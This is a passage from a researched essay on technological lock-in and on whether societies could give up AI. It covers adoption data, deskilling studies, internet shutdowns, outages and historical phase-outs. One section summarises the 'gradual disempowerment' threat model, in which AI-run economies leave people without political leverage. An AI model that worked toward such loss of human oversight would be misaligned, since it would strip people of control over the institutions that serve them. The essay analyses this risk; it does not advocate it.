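| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 60 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 70 | 9 | 12 | 31 |
| 0 | 80 | 8 | 13 | 51 |

The last column shows why delay matters. Eleven friends can organise a return while 20 people are still on the old system, but once everyone has left it, a return takes a majority. A government could solve this by ordering everyone back at once, which would make all 80 better off. This is the best economic argument for removing a technology by law instead of waiting for people to give it up.

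The example doesn't explain why 60 people left a better system. The first person to switch would have received about 5 instead of 16. A supplier might have given the new system away for a while, or persuaded people that it would soon improve.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that people often get stuck like this. If everyone would gain by switching, a company can profit by organising the switch, for instance by selling below cost at first and raising the price later. They also dispute the most famous example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard. Another economist, David, had argued that QWERTY survived because typists had already learned it. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the experiments favouring the rival Dvorak keyboard were dubious, and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most. Puffert replies that people often cannot foresee which technology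 will turn out better, so nobody knows which switch to organise.

Liebowitz and Margolis have a good case when one product competes with another. Their argument is weaker when people want to give up a kind of product altogether, because there may be no company that would profit from organising that.

### What builds up around a technology

**Other systems come to rely on it.** Railways still use a track width that George Stephenson took from horse-drawn coal carts. Puffert notes that none of the original track or rolling stock is still in use. The width has lasted because railways replace equipment piece by piece, and new wheels have to fit the existing track. Similarly, the internet's original addresses allow for only about 4.3 billion devices, and in the mid-1990s engineers published a replacement that allows for vastly more. Thirty years later, most networks still support the old addresses,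 because a computer that used only the new ones would have trouble reaching many websites.

**Old equipment and skills disappear.** Copper telephone lines supply power to the phone, so a simple phone keeps working in a power cut. Phone companies in many countries are replacing these lines with internet calling, which needs a powered router at home. Once a company has removed the copper and its engineers have retired, it would have to lay new lines and train new engineers to go back.

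This loss can worsen lock-in until people would no longer gain even by all going back together. If the old system in the example loses 1 from its basic value each year, because spare parts run out and people forget how to use it, it will be worth 5 after three years. If all 80 people then went back, each would get 13, the same as from staying on the new system. After that, a law ordering everyone back would make them worse off unless someone first rebuilt what they had lost.

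**Companies and workers gain an interest in keeping it.** Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, spent many years lobbying against free online filing run by the American tax authority. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) expects AI to create a larger interest group, which he calls "AI-loyalists", made up of AI companies, the firms that serve them and everyone whose job depends on them. They would have money and political influence, and good reason to fear AI's removal, since they would lose their livelihoods.

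Large investments add to this pressure. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the "hedging circle" in electricity supply. Planners feared shortages, so they built enough capacity to meet generous forecasts of demand. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, and demand rose to match the forecasts. AI companies could repeat this if they build data centres for customers they don't have yet, then cut prices to attract them.

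**Anyone who gives up a technology alone falls behind those who keep it.** A trading firm that went back to placing orders by telephone would lose money to competitors whose computers react in a fraction of a second, even if it didn't need to share a system with them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI to put the same pressure on most companies, because those that insist on close human oversight will be slower and more expensive. They expect governments to face it too, especially in defence.

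### How much do businesses depend on AI?

Estimates of the share of businesses that use AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten, mainly because researchers count different things. The US Census Bureau asks firms of every size whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that pace it would pass half around the end of 2029. The share is already 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees, according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

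Ramp, a business payments company, found that 55.9% of the firms in its data paid for an AI product in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents this as more than half of all businesses, which is too broad because the data cover only Ramp's sample. The consultancy McKinsey reported the highest figure, with nearly nine in ten respondents saying that their organisation regularly used AI somewhere. But Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that 36% of these respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

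Many firms use AI but do not yet seem to depend on it heavily. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In the survey, 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives predicted that over the next three years, AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut jobs by 0.7%.

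Small firms mostly use AI for work they could easily go back to doing themselves. Scribner (2026) reports in *How small businesses are really using AI around the country* that, among 2,474 surveyed owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, 64% used AI to write marketing material and 15% used it to write or fix software. A shop that lost its AI could write its own advertisements, but a company whose software calls an AI model thousands of times a day would find the loss harder to manage. The same surveys count each of them as one user.

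### Doctors without their AI

The best evidence on whether people lose skills to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Detection software marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had grown used to this software performed without it. They compared unassisted examinations from the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced the software. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results for 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 examinations. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before the software was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

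A fall of six percentage points matters to patients, but the study did not assign examinations at random. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the season may have had an effect.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

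| Share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, the software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly worse afterwards than before. The results for the experienced doctors are more reliable, because three of the less experienced ones performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower afterwards, with a margin of error from 24% lower to 12% higher. Adjusted for other differences, the odds of finding an adenoma in Poland were 31% lower after the software arrived. The Norwegian results are therefore consistent with a small loss of skill, but hardly with one as large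 as in Poland.

Both studies may be right. The Polish centres were still using the software for other patients, so their doctors may have become less attentive whenever it was off. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it and knew they had to rely on themselves again.

All of these doctors had learned to find polyps without AI. A doctor trained with the software from the start might have no earlier skill to return to. Kulveit and colleagues expect this problem to begin before AI can do a job well, because people will not spend years learning work they expect a machine to take over, and employers will not pay to train them.

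### When governments no longer need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from single skills to whole societies. In their view, economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on people's work. About 60% of American national income goes to workers. Governments get most of their revenue from taxes that working people pay, and they depend on soldiers and police officers who can refuse an order.

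If AI did most of this work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies, much as some states rely on oil revenue, and it would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes, neither of which requires an AI system to plot against anyone. In the milder one, people stay comfortable or even grow richer while losing their influence. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

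This adds a political obstacle to removal. People who wanted to get rid of AI at that stage could no longer pressure the government by going on strike, because it would not need their labour. Taxing AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs could also deepen the dependence on AI, because both the government and the people it supported would then rely on money from those companies.

Jedlička objects that this account includes many ways in which AI's influence reinforces itself, but hardly any in which people notice and push back, as they often have during earlier upheavals. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths, which would make a single worldwide loss of control less likely.

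The drift toward dependence on AI isn't automatic. Kulveit and colleagues argue that those who resist AI will lose out to those who don't, but their argument is more convincing for countries than for companies. A government can bind every company in its market with one law, as it does with safety rules, so that none gains by ignoring it. Nobody can impose such a law on rival governments. Resistance would also have to come fairly early, while people still had some power because they could strike and paid taxes.

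### Could firms still go back?

This argument may be premature, because Arthur's lock-in depends on customers staying with their supplier, and firms can change AI suppliers easily. Programs send instructions to a model largely in ordinary language, so a company can often send the same instructions to a competitor's model after small changes to its code and a round of testing.

Being able to switch AI suppliers easily protects a firm against a bad supplier, but it doesn't help the firm do without AI. Households in many countries can change their electricity company in a few minutes, but they depend on electricity just as much. Easy switching may increase dependence on AI in general, since a firm that can always find another supplier has less reason to keep employees who could do the work themselves.

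A better argument that AI could still be removed is that adoption is shallow. If executives use it for an hour and a half a week and see no effect on productivity, most firms could still give it up easily. But this is the early stage of Collingridge's dilemma, when a technology is easy to remove and few people can point to harm serious enough to justify removing it.

For that stage, Collingridge advised keeping other options open and preferring technologies that people can correct quickly and cheaply. He distrusted projects that took years to build, came in very large units, cost a great deal upfront and needed specialised infrastructure. Giant data centres have most of these features.

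People who use AI can keep the option of giving it up mainly by practising without it, but their results are likely to be worse while they practise. The less experienced doctors in Norway found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with the software and 31.9% before they had it. If a clinic made such doctors do every fifth examination unaided, they would miss polyps in about 1.5 more patients out of every 100. A competing clinic that skipped this practice would get slightly better results for as long as its software kept working.

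## What happens when the internet or an AI service is suddenly taken away?

De Garis predicted that people would starve if they lost the internet and every computer overnight. Nobody has been able to test this, but there is some evidence about the effects of smaller losses. Governments have cut whole countries off from the internet for days or months, and a single faulty update stopped millions of computers in one morning.

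About 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, according to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. The share is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. These figures understate how many people depend on the internet, because someone who has never been online may still eat imported grain that a shipping company tracks by computer.

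### What fails first

How soon a service fails depends on how much it has in reserve and how much its staff can do by hand. Most card payments need a bank's approval within seconds, so they stop at once, and cash machines often stop with them. Emergency calls also fail at once if the phone network runs over the same cables as the internet. Hospitals lose access to patient records and test results but can keep treating people, more slowly, with paper forms. Shops and factories last longer because they have stock, though a supermarket may hold only a few days' supply of fresh food.

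Electricity is the most important service on the list, since nearly everything else needs it. Grid operators usually have their own communication lines, and some can still work the switches by hand. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers drove to the substations and restored it within hours. A more automated grid might have taken longer to recover.

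At 5 p.m. on 29 September 2025, a shutdown of the fibre-optic network cut off all of Afghanistan. For 48 hours, people had no internet and could not make mobile calls or send texts, according to the UN's *Out of reach* (2025). CBS News (2025) reported that air traffic control systems went offline, which halted flights, and that people could not use their banks. AFP's *Error 404* (2025) describes chaotic hospitals and residents of Herat and Kandahar travelling to border towns to pick up a signal from Iran or Pakistan. The Taliban government gave no official explanation. Pajhwok's *Internet, telecom services partially restored in Afghanistan* (2025) cites a source close to the government who said that the prime minister had ordered the service back on.

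Although Afghanistan is poor and has relatively few internet users, it coped badly without the internet because its phones failed too.

### Egypt and Iran

Governments now often shut down internet access. Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* (2026) counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most on record. Most affected a region or a few services rather than a whole country.

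Egypt's internet shutdown in January 2011 lasted five days. Schwartz (2011) reported in *Egypt Takes $90 Million Hit From Internet Blackout* that the government also blocked mobile networks and text messages, and that the stock exchange was offline by that Friday.

Iran has gone much further. It cut access for several weeks around its 12-day war in June 2025, according to New Lines Magazine's *Iran's internet blackout was decades in the making*, and again during mass protests in January 2026. Most accounts put the January blackout at about 20 days, though New Lines says seven. The longest shutdown began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked, and lasted 88 days (Amjadi, 2026, *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran*). NetBlocks, which monitors internet access worldwide, called it the longest nationwide outage ever recorded, according to SBS (2026). RFE/RL's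 *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians* gives that record to Libya, which was offline for nearly six months in 2011, but Libya had about a fifteenth of Iran's population.

Iran could keep this up for so long because it kept some services running. Internet traffic across its borders fell to about 1% of normal, but a slow national network still carried some basic services, state-controlled news and domestic messaging. Senior officials had SIM cards that reached the global internet. The government later sold a service called "Internet Pro" to selected businesses, and in April Iran's Chamber of Commerce said that 91,000 holders of commercial cards would be invited to register. A spokesman for Iran's trade guilds objected that sellers gain little from access if their customers don't have it.

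People still suffered badly. Iran's communications minister said that about 10 million people had jobs that depended on the internet. Afshin Kolahi, a member of the Chamber of Commerce, estimated that 300,000 to 500,000 workers in small online businesses were at risk of losing theirs. At times Tehran residents paid about $7.50 for a gigabyte of data, a hundred times the usual price, according to figures in Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). The owner of a clothing business told ThePrint that the job cuts and the recession came mainly from "the digital siege, not the bombs". Nobody can precisely separate the shutdown's effects from those of the air strikes, high inflation and American blockade of Iran's ports.

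The businesses did not recover when the connection returned. Just after the shutdown ended, 86% of the old connections were working, but traffic was only about 40% of its earlier level. A video maker in Isfahan told the Associated Press that he had been "erased from the algorithm" and that others like him had sold their equipment to survive.

Iran is the best evidence against de Garis so far, because a country of 90 million people went nearly three months without the global internet and did not collapse. But the test was much milder than the one he described, since Iranians kept their computers, most of their phone service and a working domestic network. The government may also find such a shutdown harder to repeat. In September 2026, a deputy communications minister said that if satellite internet terminals became common, the state would have to cut electricity to stop people getting online,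 according to Digital Impact Lab (2026), in *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*. Cutting electricity would be far more dangerous than cutting internet access.

### What a day offline costs

The most widely used method for estimating the cost of a shutdown comes from West's *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year* (2016). He multiplies a country's output by the fraction of the year it spent offline and by the share of output that comes from the digital economy. He then adds $1.54 of indirect losses for every dollar of direct loss, a ratio he took from a 2009 study of internet jobs in the United States.

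ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) gives the direct part of this calculation. Iran produces about $371.2 billion a year, or $1,017 million a day, and the digital economy accounts for about 4% of it. A day offline therefore costs

0.04 × $1,017 million ≈ $41 million.

Over 88 days that comes to about $3.6 billion, or 1% of a year's output. Adding West's indirect losses would raise the daily figure to $103 million.

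Other methods give very different results. The accountancy firm Deloitte proposed a rule that a total shutdown costs at least 1.9% of daily output in a highly connected country, 1% in a moderately connected one and 0.4% in a poorly connected one (summarised in Global Network Initiative, *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*, 2016). *Net Loss* (Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem, 2024) compared 92 countries statistically and found that each extra day of shutdown was associated with a loss of $86.58 per person. The table applies these methods to Iran and adds two estimates made specifically for Iran, Kolahi's and a NetBlocks figure from University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can’t afford to shut down the internet forever*.

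| Method | Cost to Iran of one day offline |
| --- | --- |
| Deloitte's rule, treating Iran as moderately connected | $10 million |
| NetBlocks | $37 million |
| ASL19 | $41 million |
| Kolahi, direct and indirect losses | $70–80 million |
| West | $103 million |
| Tagat and colleagues | $7.8 billion |

The last figure cannot be right for Iran, because it is more than the whole country produces in a day. Governments tend to cut off the internet during wars, coups and riots, which damage the economy anyway, so a researcher comparing countries can easily attribute all the damage to the shutdown. The Internet Society (2025), where the three researchers work, tries to avoid this by predicting shutdowns from elections and earlier shutdowns, which it assumes have no direct effect on the economy. That assumption is doubtful, since investors often wait for an election result. The method can also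 produce very small estimates. In the Society's example, a ten-day shutdown of all of India costs $83 million, while West's formula, applied to the same figure for Indian output, gives about $40 billion.

Estimates of a shutdown's cost also depend on smaller choices, such as the exchange rate. Iran's communications ministry put the damage at 5 trillion tomans a day, which is $38 million at the official rate and $32 million at the market rate. Both ASL19 and West assume that the digital economy produces nothing during a shutdown, which is too pessimistic for a country with a domestic network. They also count every missed sale as permanently lost, although some customers buy a week later. But Deloitte's rule and ASL19's sum leave out losses from businesses that close permanently and skilled workers who emigrate.

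The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that Egypt's shutdown cost $18 million a day, or $90 million in all (Associated Press, 2011, *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says*). It warned that the lasting damage could be greater, because foreign companies would no longer trust the network. All of these estimates are best read as rough orders of magnitude, but in each of them a short shutdown costs a country much less than a deep recession does.

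### Protests during a blackout

Governments often cut off the internet to stop protests, with mixed results. In Cairo, protesters had mostly gathered in and around Tahrir Square before the shutdown. On 28 January 2011, the first day without internet or mobile phones, protests broke out all over the city, and by 6 p.m. they had overwhelmed the police. President Mubarak resigned two weeks later. Hassanpour (2017) argues in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest* that the blackout helped to spread the protests. In *The ‘Kill Switch’ as ‘Suicide Switch’*, Gerbaudo (2013) also thinks it brought people onto the streets.

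The date weakens this evidence. The 28th was a Friday, and organisers had already called for mass protests after midday prayers, so the crowds would probably have grown without the blackout. The blackout better explains why the crowds were so scattered than why they grew.

*Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness* (Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo, 2020) looked at daily records of protest in African countries that had shutdowns between 2017 and mid-2019. After a shutdown, existing protests often grew or carried on as before. The paper also cites Rydzak's earlier finding that riots in India increased in the days after a local shutdown. Governments are most likely to order a shutdown when they expect trouble, so the same pattern could appear even if shutdowns had no effect.

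Iran's protests of January 2026 ended after security forces killed thousands of people and detained tens of thousands, during an internet blackout that made it harder for the outside world to see what was happening. The killings are a more likely reason the protests ended than the loss of the internet. Still, the case shows that people angry about losing a service may be unable to get it back if the state is willing to shoot them.

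### Three accidents

Accidental failures come without warning, and nobody chooses in advance which services to spare. In that respect they are closer to what de Garis had in mind.

| Failure | Scale | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rogers, a Canadian phone and internet company, 8 July 2022 | More than 12 million customers | About 26 hours |
| CrowdStrike, a security software company, 19 July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers | Nearly all back online after ten days |
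| Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, 20 October 2025 | More than 17 million user reports of faults, across some 60 countries | About 15 hours |

The Rogers failure began when engineers removed a filter during an upgrade, which flooded the company's main routers with more data than they could handle. Debit card payments failed across Canada, even for people who used other phone companies, because the payment network Interac relied on Rogers. Many Rogers customers could not reach the emergency number 911 because their phones were still connected to Rogers' masts and did not search for another company's signal. The engineers needed the broken network to repair it, and many could not phone one another. Rogers had to send them competitors' SIM cards, and took 14 hours to find the cause.

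CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already installed it crashed each time they started, and in most cases someone had to go to each machine and delete a file. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day, and Delta cancelled about 7,000 over five days. The insurer Parametrix estimated that America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Jeffrey Tully and colleagues later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they examined, including in some systems that staff use directly to treat patients. They did not measure whether patients died as a result.

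Microsoft estimated that the update hit less than 1% of all Windows computers. It still caused so much trouble because airlines, banks and hospitals are among the companies most likely to buy expensive security software. The number of machines that fail is therefore a poor guide to the damage.

Two automated programs at AWS interfered with each other and deleted the network address of an important database service in northern Virginia. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but systems that depended on the database had already failed, and recovery took most of the day. The fault also affected a British bank and the British tax authority, although the data centres were across the Atlantic.

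None of these failures came close to causing hunger. They were survivable for the countries as a whole, but some people may well have died because they could not call an ambulance.

### Losing an AI service

AI services are much newer than the internet, and the best study of losing one concerns an event from 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used Italy's four-week loss of ChatGPT that year to compare programmers there with programmers elsewhere in Europe. Their first paper found that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that a later version, with data on more than 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub, found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of code. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), less experienced programmers produced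 more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks.

The study probably understates the effect that a complete loss of ChatGPT would have had. Italians searched for ways round the block, and anyone with a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location, could keep using it. ChatGPT had also been available for only four months, so few people had reorganised their work around it.

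Two years later, AI tools were still not obviously helping some skilled programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) let developers use AI on some randomly chosen tasks but not on others. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. Taking the tools away would have saved them time, but they would have objected because they thought the tools were helping.

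The organisation behind that experiment, METR, had trouble repeating it. In February 2026 it reported that 30% to 50% of the developers in its new study had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. METR thought the tools were now probably speeding people up, but it could no longer measure by how much, because the tasks that gained most from AI were missing from the data. The developers withheld these tasks even though they were experienced programmers who could certainly have done the work unaided, and METR was paying them.

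Some people miss a particular model as well as the work it does. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT without notice. Many users were furious, and some described the loss as the death of a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman said paying customers would get the old model back. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found that some users had built it into their work and others had grown attached to it as a companion. She concluded that taking away users' choice turned private complaints into a collective protest about rights.

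Users reacted this strongly even though they still had ChatGPT, with a newer model that was better at most tasks. But the people who posted were the ones who cared most, and they were a small minority. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice, it said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. Many of them protested again, but OpenAI went ahead.

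No one seems to have published a measurement of how an AI outage in 2026 affected people's work. This is a serious gap, because the tools can now do far more than in 2023 and many more businesses use them. Companies could fill it by recording how much work they finish during an outage and how much they catch up on afterwards.

A business can prepare for an outage by having a second AI supplier, but both suppliers may rely on the same infrastructure. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for much of the web, made both ChatGPT and its rival Claude unreachable for many users for several hours.

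### From a few days to for good

People can get through a short outage partly because they expect it to end. A shop that cannot take cards accepts cash or lets regular customers pay later. A hospital postpones routine operations, and an airline puts passengers in hotels. These measures use up cash, goodwill and staff overtime, which eventually run out. Few organisations would train clerks and print ledgers for an outage they expect to be over by the evening, but they would have to if the computers were never coming back.

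Repairs also depend on help from somewhere that still works. In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread through the shipping company Maersk, which had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. This took ten days, and its chairman said that the company lost only a fifth of its volume in that time by working manually. This is the closest thing to de Garis's scenario in a single large company. The result is encouraging, but Maersk recovered so quickly because it could buy new machines, and because one copy of a vital set of records survived in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the computer before the attack. In a worldwide loss there would be no replacement machines to buy and no undamaged office abroad.

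Cost estimates for short shutdowns cannot settle the matter either. West calculated that a week without the internet would cost the United States at least $54.1 billion in 2016. For a year-long outage, the same formula gives a loss of about 15% of national output, the most it can ever give. It assumes that the other 85% of the economy, including farms, lorries and power stations, carries on as usual. De Garis disputed that assumption, so the formula cannot be evidence against him.

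A lasting loss might cost less per day as people adapt. Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, from a site that reviews tools for getting round censorship, stops counting the cost of a social media ban after a year, on the assumption that users have moved to other platforms by then. That assumption is reasonable for a single app, but it would not apply if every platform had gone.

Even then, people might not have to starve. In 1990, before the web was open to the public, the world fed more than 5 billion people, and many farms and shops had no computer. Societies could in principle go back to working that way, if the world had fewer people than today's 8 billion or devoted more labour to food. But De Garis was talking about doing it overnight. Most of the paper forms, trained clerks and local warehouses of 1990 are gone, and replacing them would take years, while a city's food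 lasts for days.

Losing AI alone would be a much smaller shock than losing the internet. For most firms in 2026, it would probably resemble Italy's loss of ChatGPT in 2023 more than Afghanistan's internet shutdown in 2025, because they would still have phones and ordinary software to organise the recovery.

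## When have societies given up a technology they relied on?

Societies have several times given up important technologies they depended on, although in nearly all of these cases people found another way to do the same job. A government that decides to withdraw a technology can set a date years ahead and pay for replacements, so people are not taken by surprise as they are in an outage.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

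Japan's supposed abandonment of guns is the most romantic case, but also the weakest. Portuguese adventurers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long period of civil war, and Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers. By 1575 guns had prevailed over swords, according to Kirkus Reviews in its summary of Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Perrin, a professor of English, argued that the Japanese rejected guns after 1637 for more than 200 years, until American warships arrived.

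Japanese historians have largely dismissed this account, according to Enomoto's study of Japanese gun control. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, restricted gunmaking and made people register their guns, but did not abolish them. Lords kept guns in their armouries. *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (David Howell, 2009) describes how farmers used guns to drive animals off their crops. Guns became less important mainly because the wars had ended and no foreign army threatened the country.

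*Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)*, a blog post by lupusyonderboy, who admits to being no specialist, replies that Perrin may have been wrong about why guns declined in Japan but right that they did. Part 4 (2021) quotes Alexander Astroth, who thinks the shoguns deliberately ended the manufacture and improvement of guns in the 17th century. But even if Astroth is right, Japan mostly stopped developing guns and kept the ones it had.

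### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel burns at the wrong moment. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. Several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, but by the late 1930s about 90% of American petrol was leaded.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first limits on lead in petrol in 1973, both to protect people's health and because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were about to fit to new cars. Older cars kept using leaded fuel, so filling stations sold both kinds for years. In 1985 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90% within a year. It estimated that this would cost about $600 million in 1986 and bring more than ten times as much in benefits. The ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles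 took effect in 1996, 23 years after the first limits.

In July 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. People who profited from the lead additive helped delay the phase-out. In 2010 Innospec, which made the additive, admitted bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

Nobody had to drive less because of the ban on leaded petrol, since refiners could make high-quality petrol in other ways at slightly higher cost. A country that kept using lead saved a little money but poisoned its own children, so it gained no real advantage over its neighbours.

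### CFCs

Midgley also helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used to cool refrigerators, propel sprays and expand plastic foam. By the mid-1980s factories were making about a million tonnes of them a year. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica.

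Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They soon tightened this to a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. A few companies made most of the supply, and DuPont, which made about a quarter, expected to sell the replacements. Treaty members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich members paid poorer ones to convert their factories. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

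The Montreal Protocol mainly stopped companies from making CFCs. People kept their old refrigerators until they wore out, which made the change much easier to accept.

Scientists can also detect violations without entering a factory. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. Other countries could not detect a secret AI training run this way, because it would leave no gas in the atmosphere for them to sample.

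### German nuclear power

In 2000, when nuclear reactors supplied about 30% of Germany's electricity, the government agreed with the power companies to close them gradually. A later government decided in 2010 to let the reactors run longer, but reversed that decision within months, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan. Eight reactors closed almost at once, and the last three closed in April 2023.

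Germany's nuclear phase-out is a stronger test than leaded petrol because the substitute cost much more. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 paper that the phase-out was costing about $12 billion a year. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and most of the cost came from about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The estimate covers the years soon after 2011, when Germany had less wind and solar power than it does now. The government also agreed in 2021 to pay the plant operators about €2.4 billion in compensation.

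Germany therefore gave up a valuable technology, nuclear power, while neighboring France kept it. But the phase-out took 23 years, and Germany never went without electricity. Many of the harms were also hard to notice, since nobody can tell which deaths from lung or heart disease the extra coal smoke caused.

### The Amish

The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America, decide about technology device by device. Each local church, usually a few dozen families, has its own rules, which its members reaffirm twice a year. They mainly consider how a device will affect family and community life.

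Amish decisions about technology can look inconsistent to outsiders. Donald Kraybill explains in *The Riddle of Amish Culture* (1989) that Amish churches in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, turned against home telephones around 1910, after some families had installed them. The churches later allowed shared phones in small sheds, where people could call a doctor but were less likely to chat at length. In the 1920s they banned tractors from fieldwork but still let farmers use engines around the barn.

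The Amish did give up these technologies, and their community has thrived, with its population doubling about every 20 years. But their churches usually decided against a device while only a few members had it. The Amish also live among people who kept these technologies. An Amish family can hire a driver, go to a modern hospital and sell furniture to customers who order it online. A country that gave up AI would have to rely on other countries in the same way.

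### Huawei in the telephone network

The American and several European governments have tried to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their mobile networks because they fear China could use it for spying or sabotage. Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung make similar equipment, so the main obstacles are money and labour.

In the United States, network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE was used mostly by small rural companies, which had bought it because it was cheap. In December 2020 Congress set aside $1.9 billion to help them replace it. The regulator later put the eligible costs at about $5 billion, so it could pay only about 40% of each claim. Companies asked for extensions, and Congress did not provide the missing $3.08 billion until December 2024.

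In July 2020 Britain gave its phone companies until the end of 2027 to remove Huawei from their 5G networks. Ministers expected the decision to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. The government set an earlier deadline for the core, which directs traffic, and then postponed it to the end of 2023. BT still missed it for some older services. Germany relied on Huawei more heavily and moved more slowly. In 2024 its phone companies agreed to clear the core by the end of 2026 and to replace the software that manages the antennas by the end of 2029, but they may keep many of the antennas.

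A rich country therefore needs roughly four to nine years to remove one supplier's hardware, even with good substitutes. Software can go faster.

### Claude in the American government

In 2026 the American government ordered its agencies to stop using an AI model they relied on. Anthropic had won a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and its Claude was the first AI model approved for classified networks, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). The contract barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" by 27 February, and the company refused (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)).

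On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies already using it six months to stop, Fortune (2026) reported. A few hours later, the United States attacked Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Engadget's *The US reportedly used Anthropic's AI for its attack on Iran*. Anthropic's Claude was mainly used to sift through intelligence reports, a source told CBS News for *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. No other company's models were running on the Pentagon's classified systems at the time, so the Pentagon could not stop using Claude immediately without losing that help during a war.

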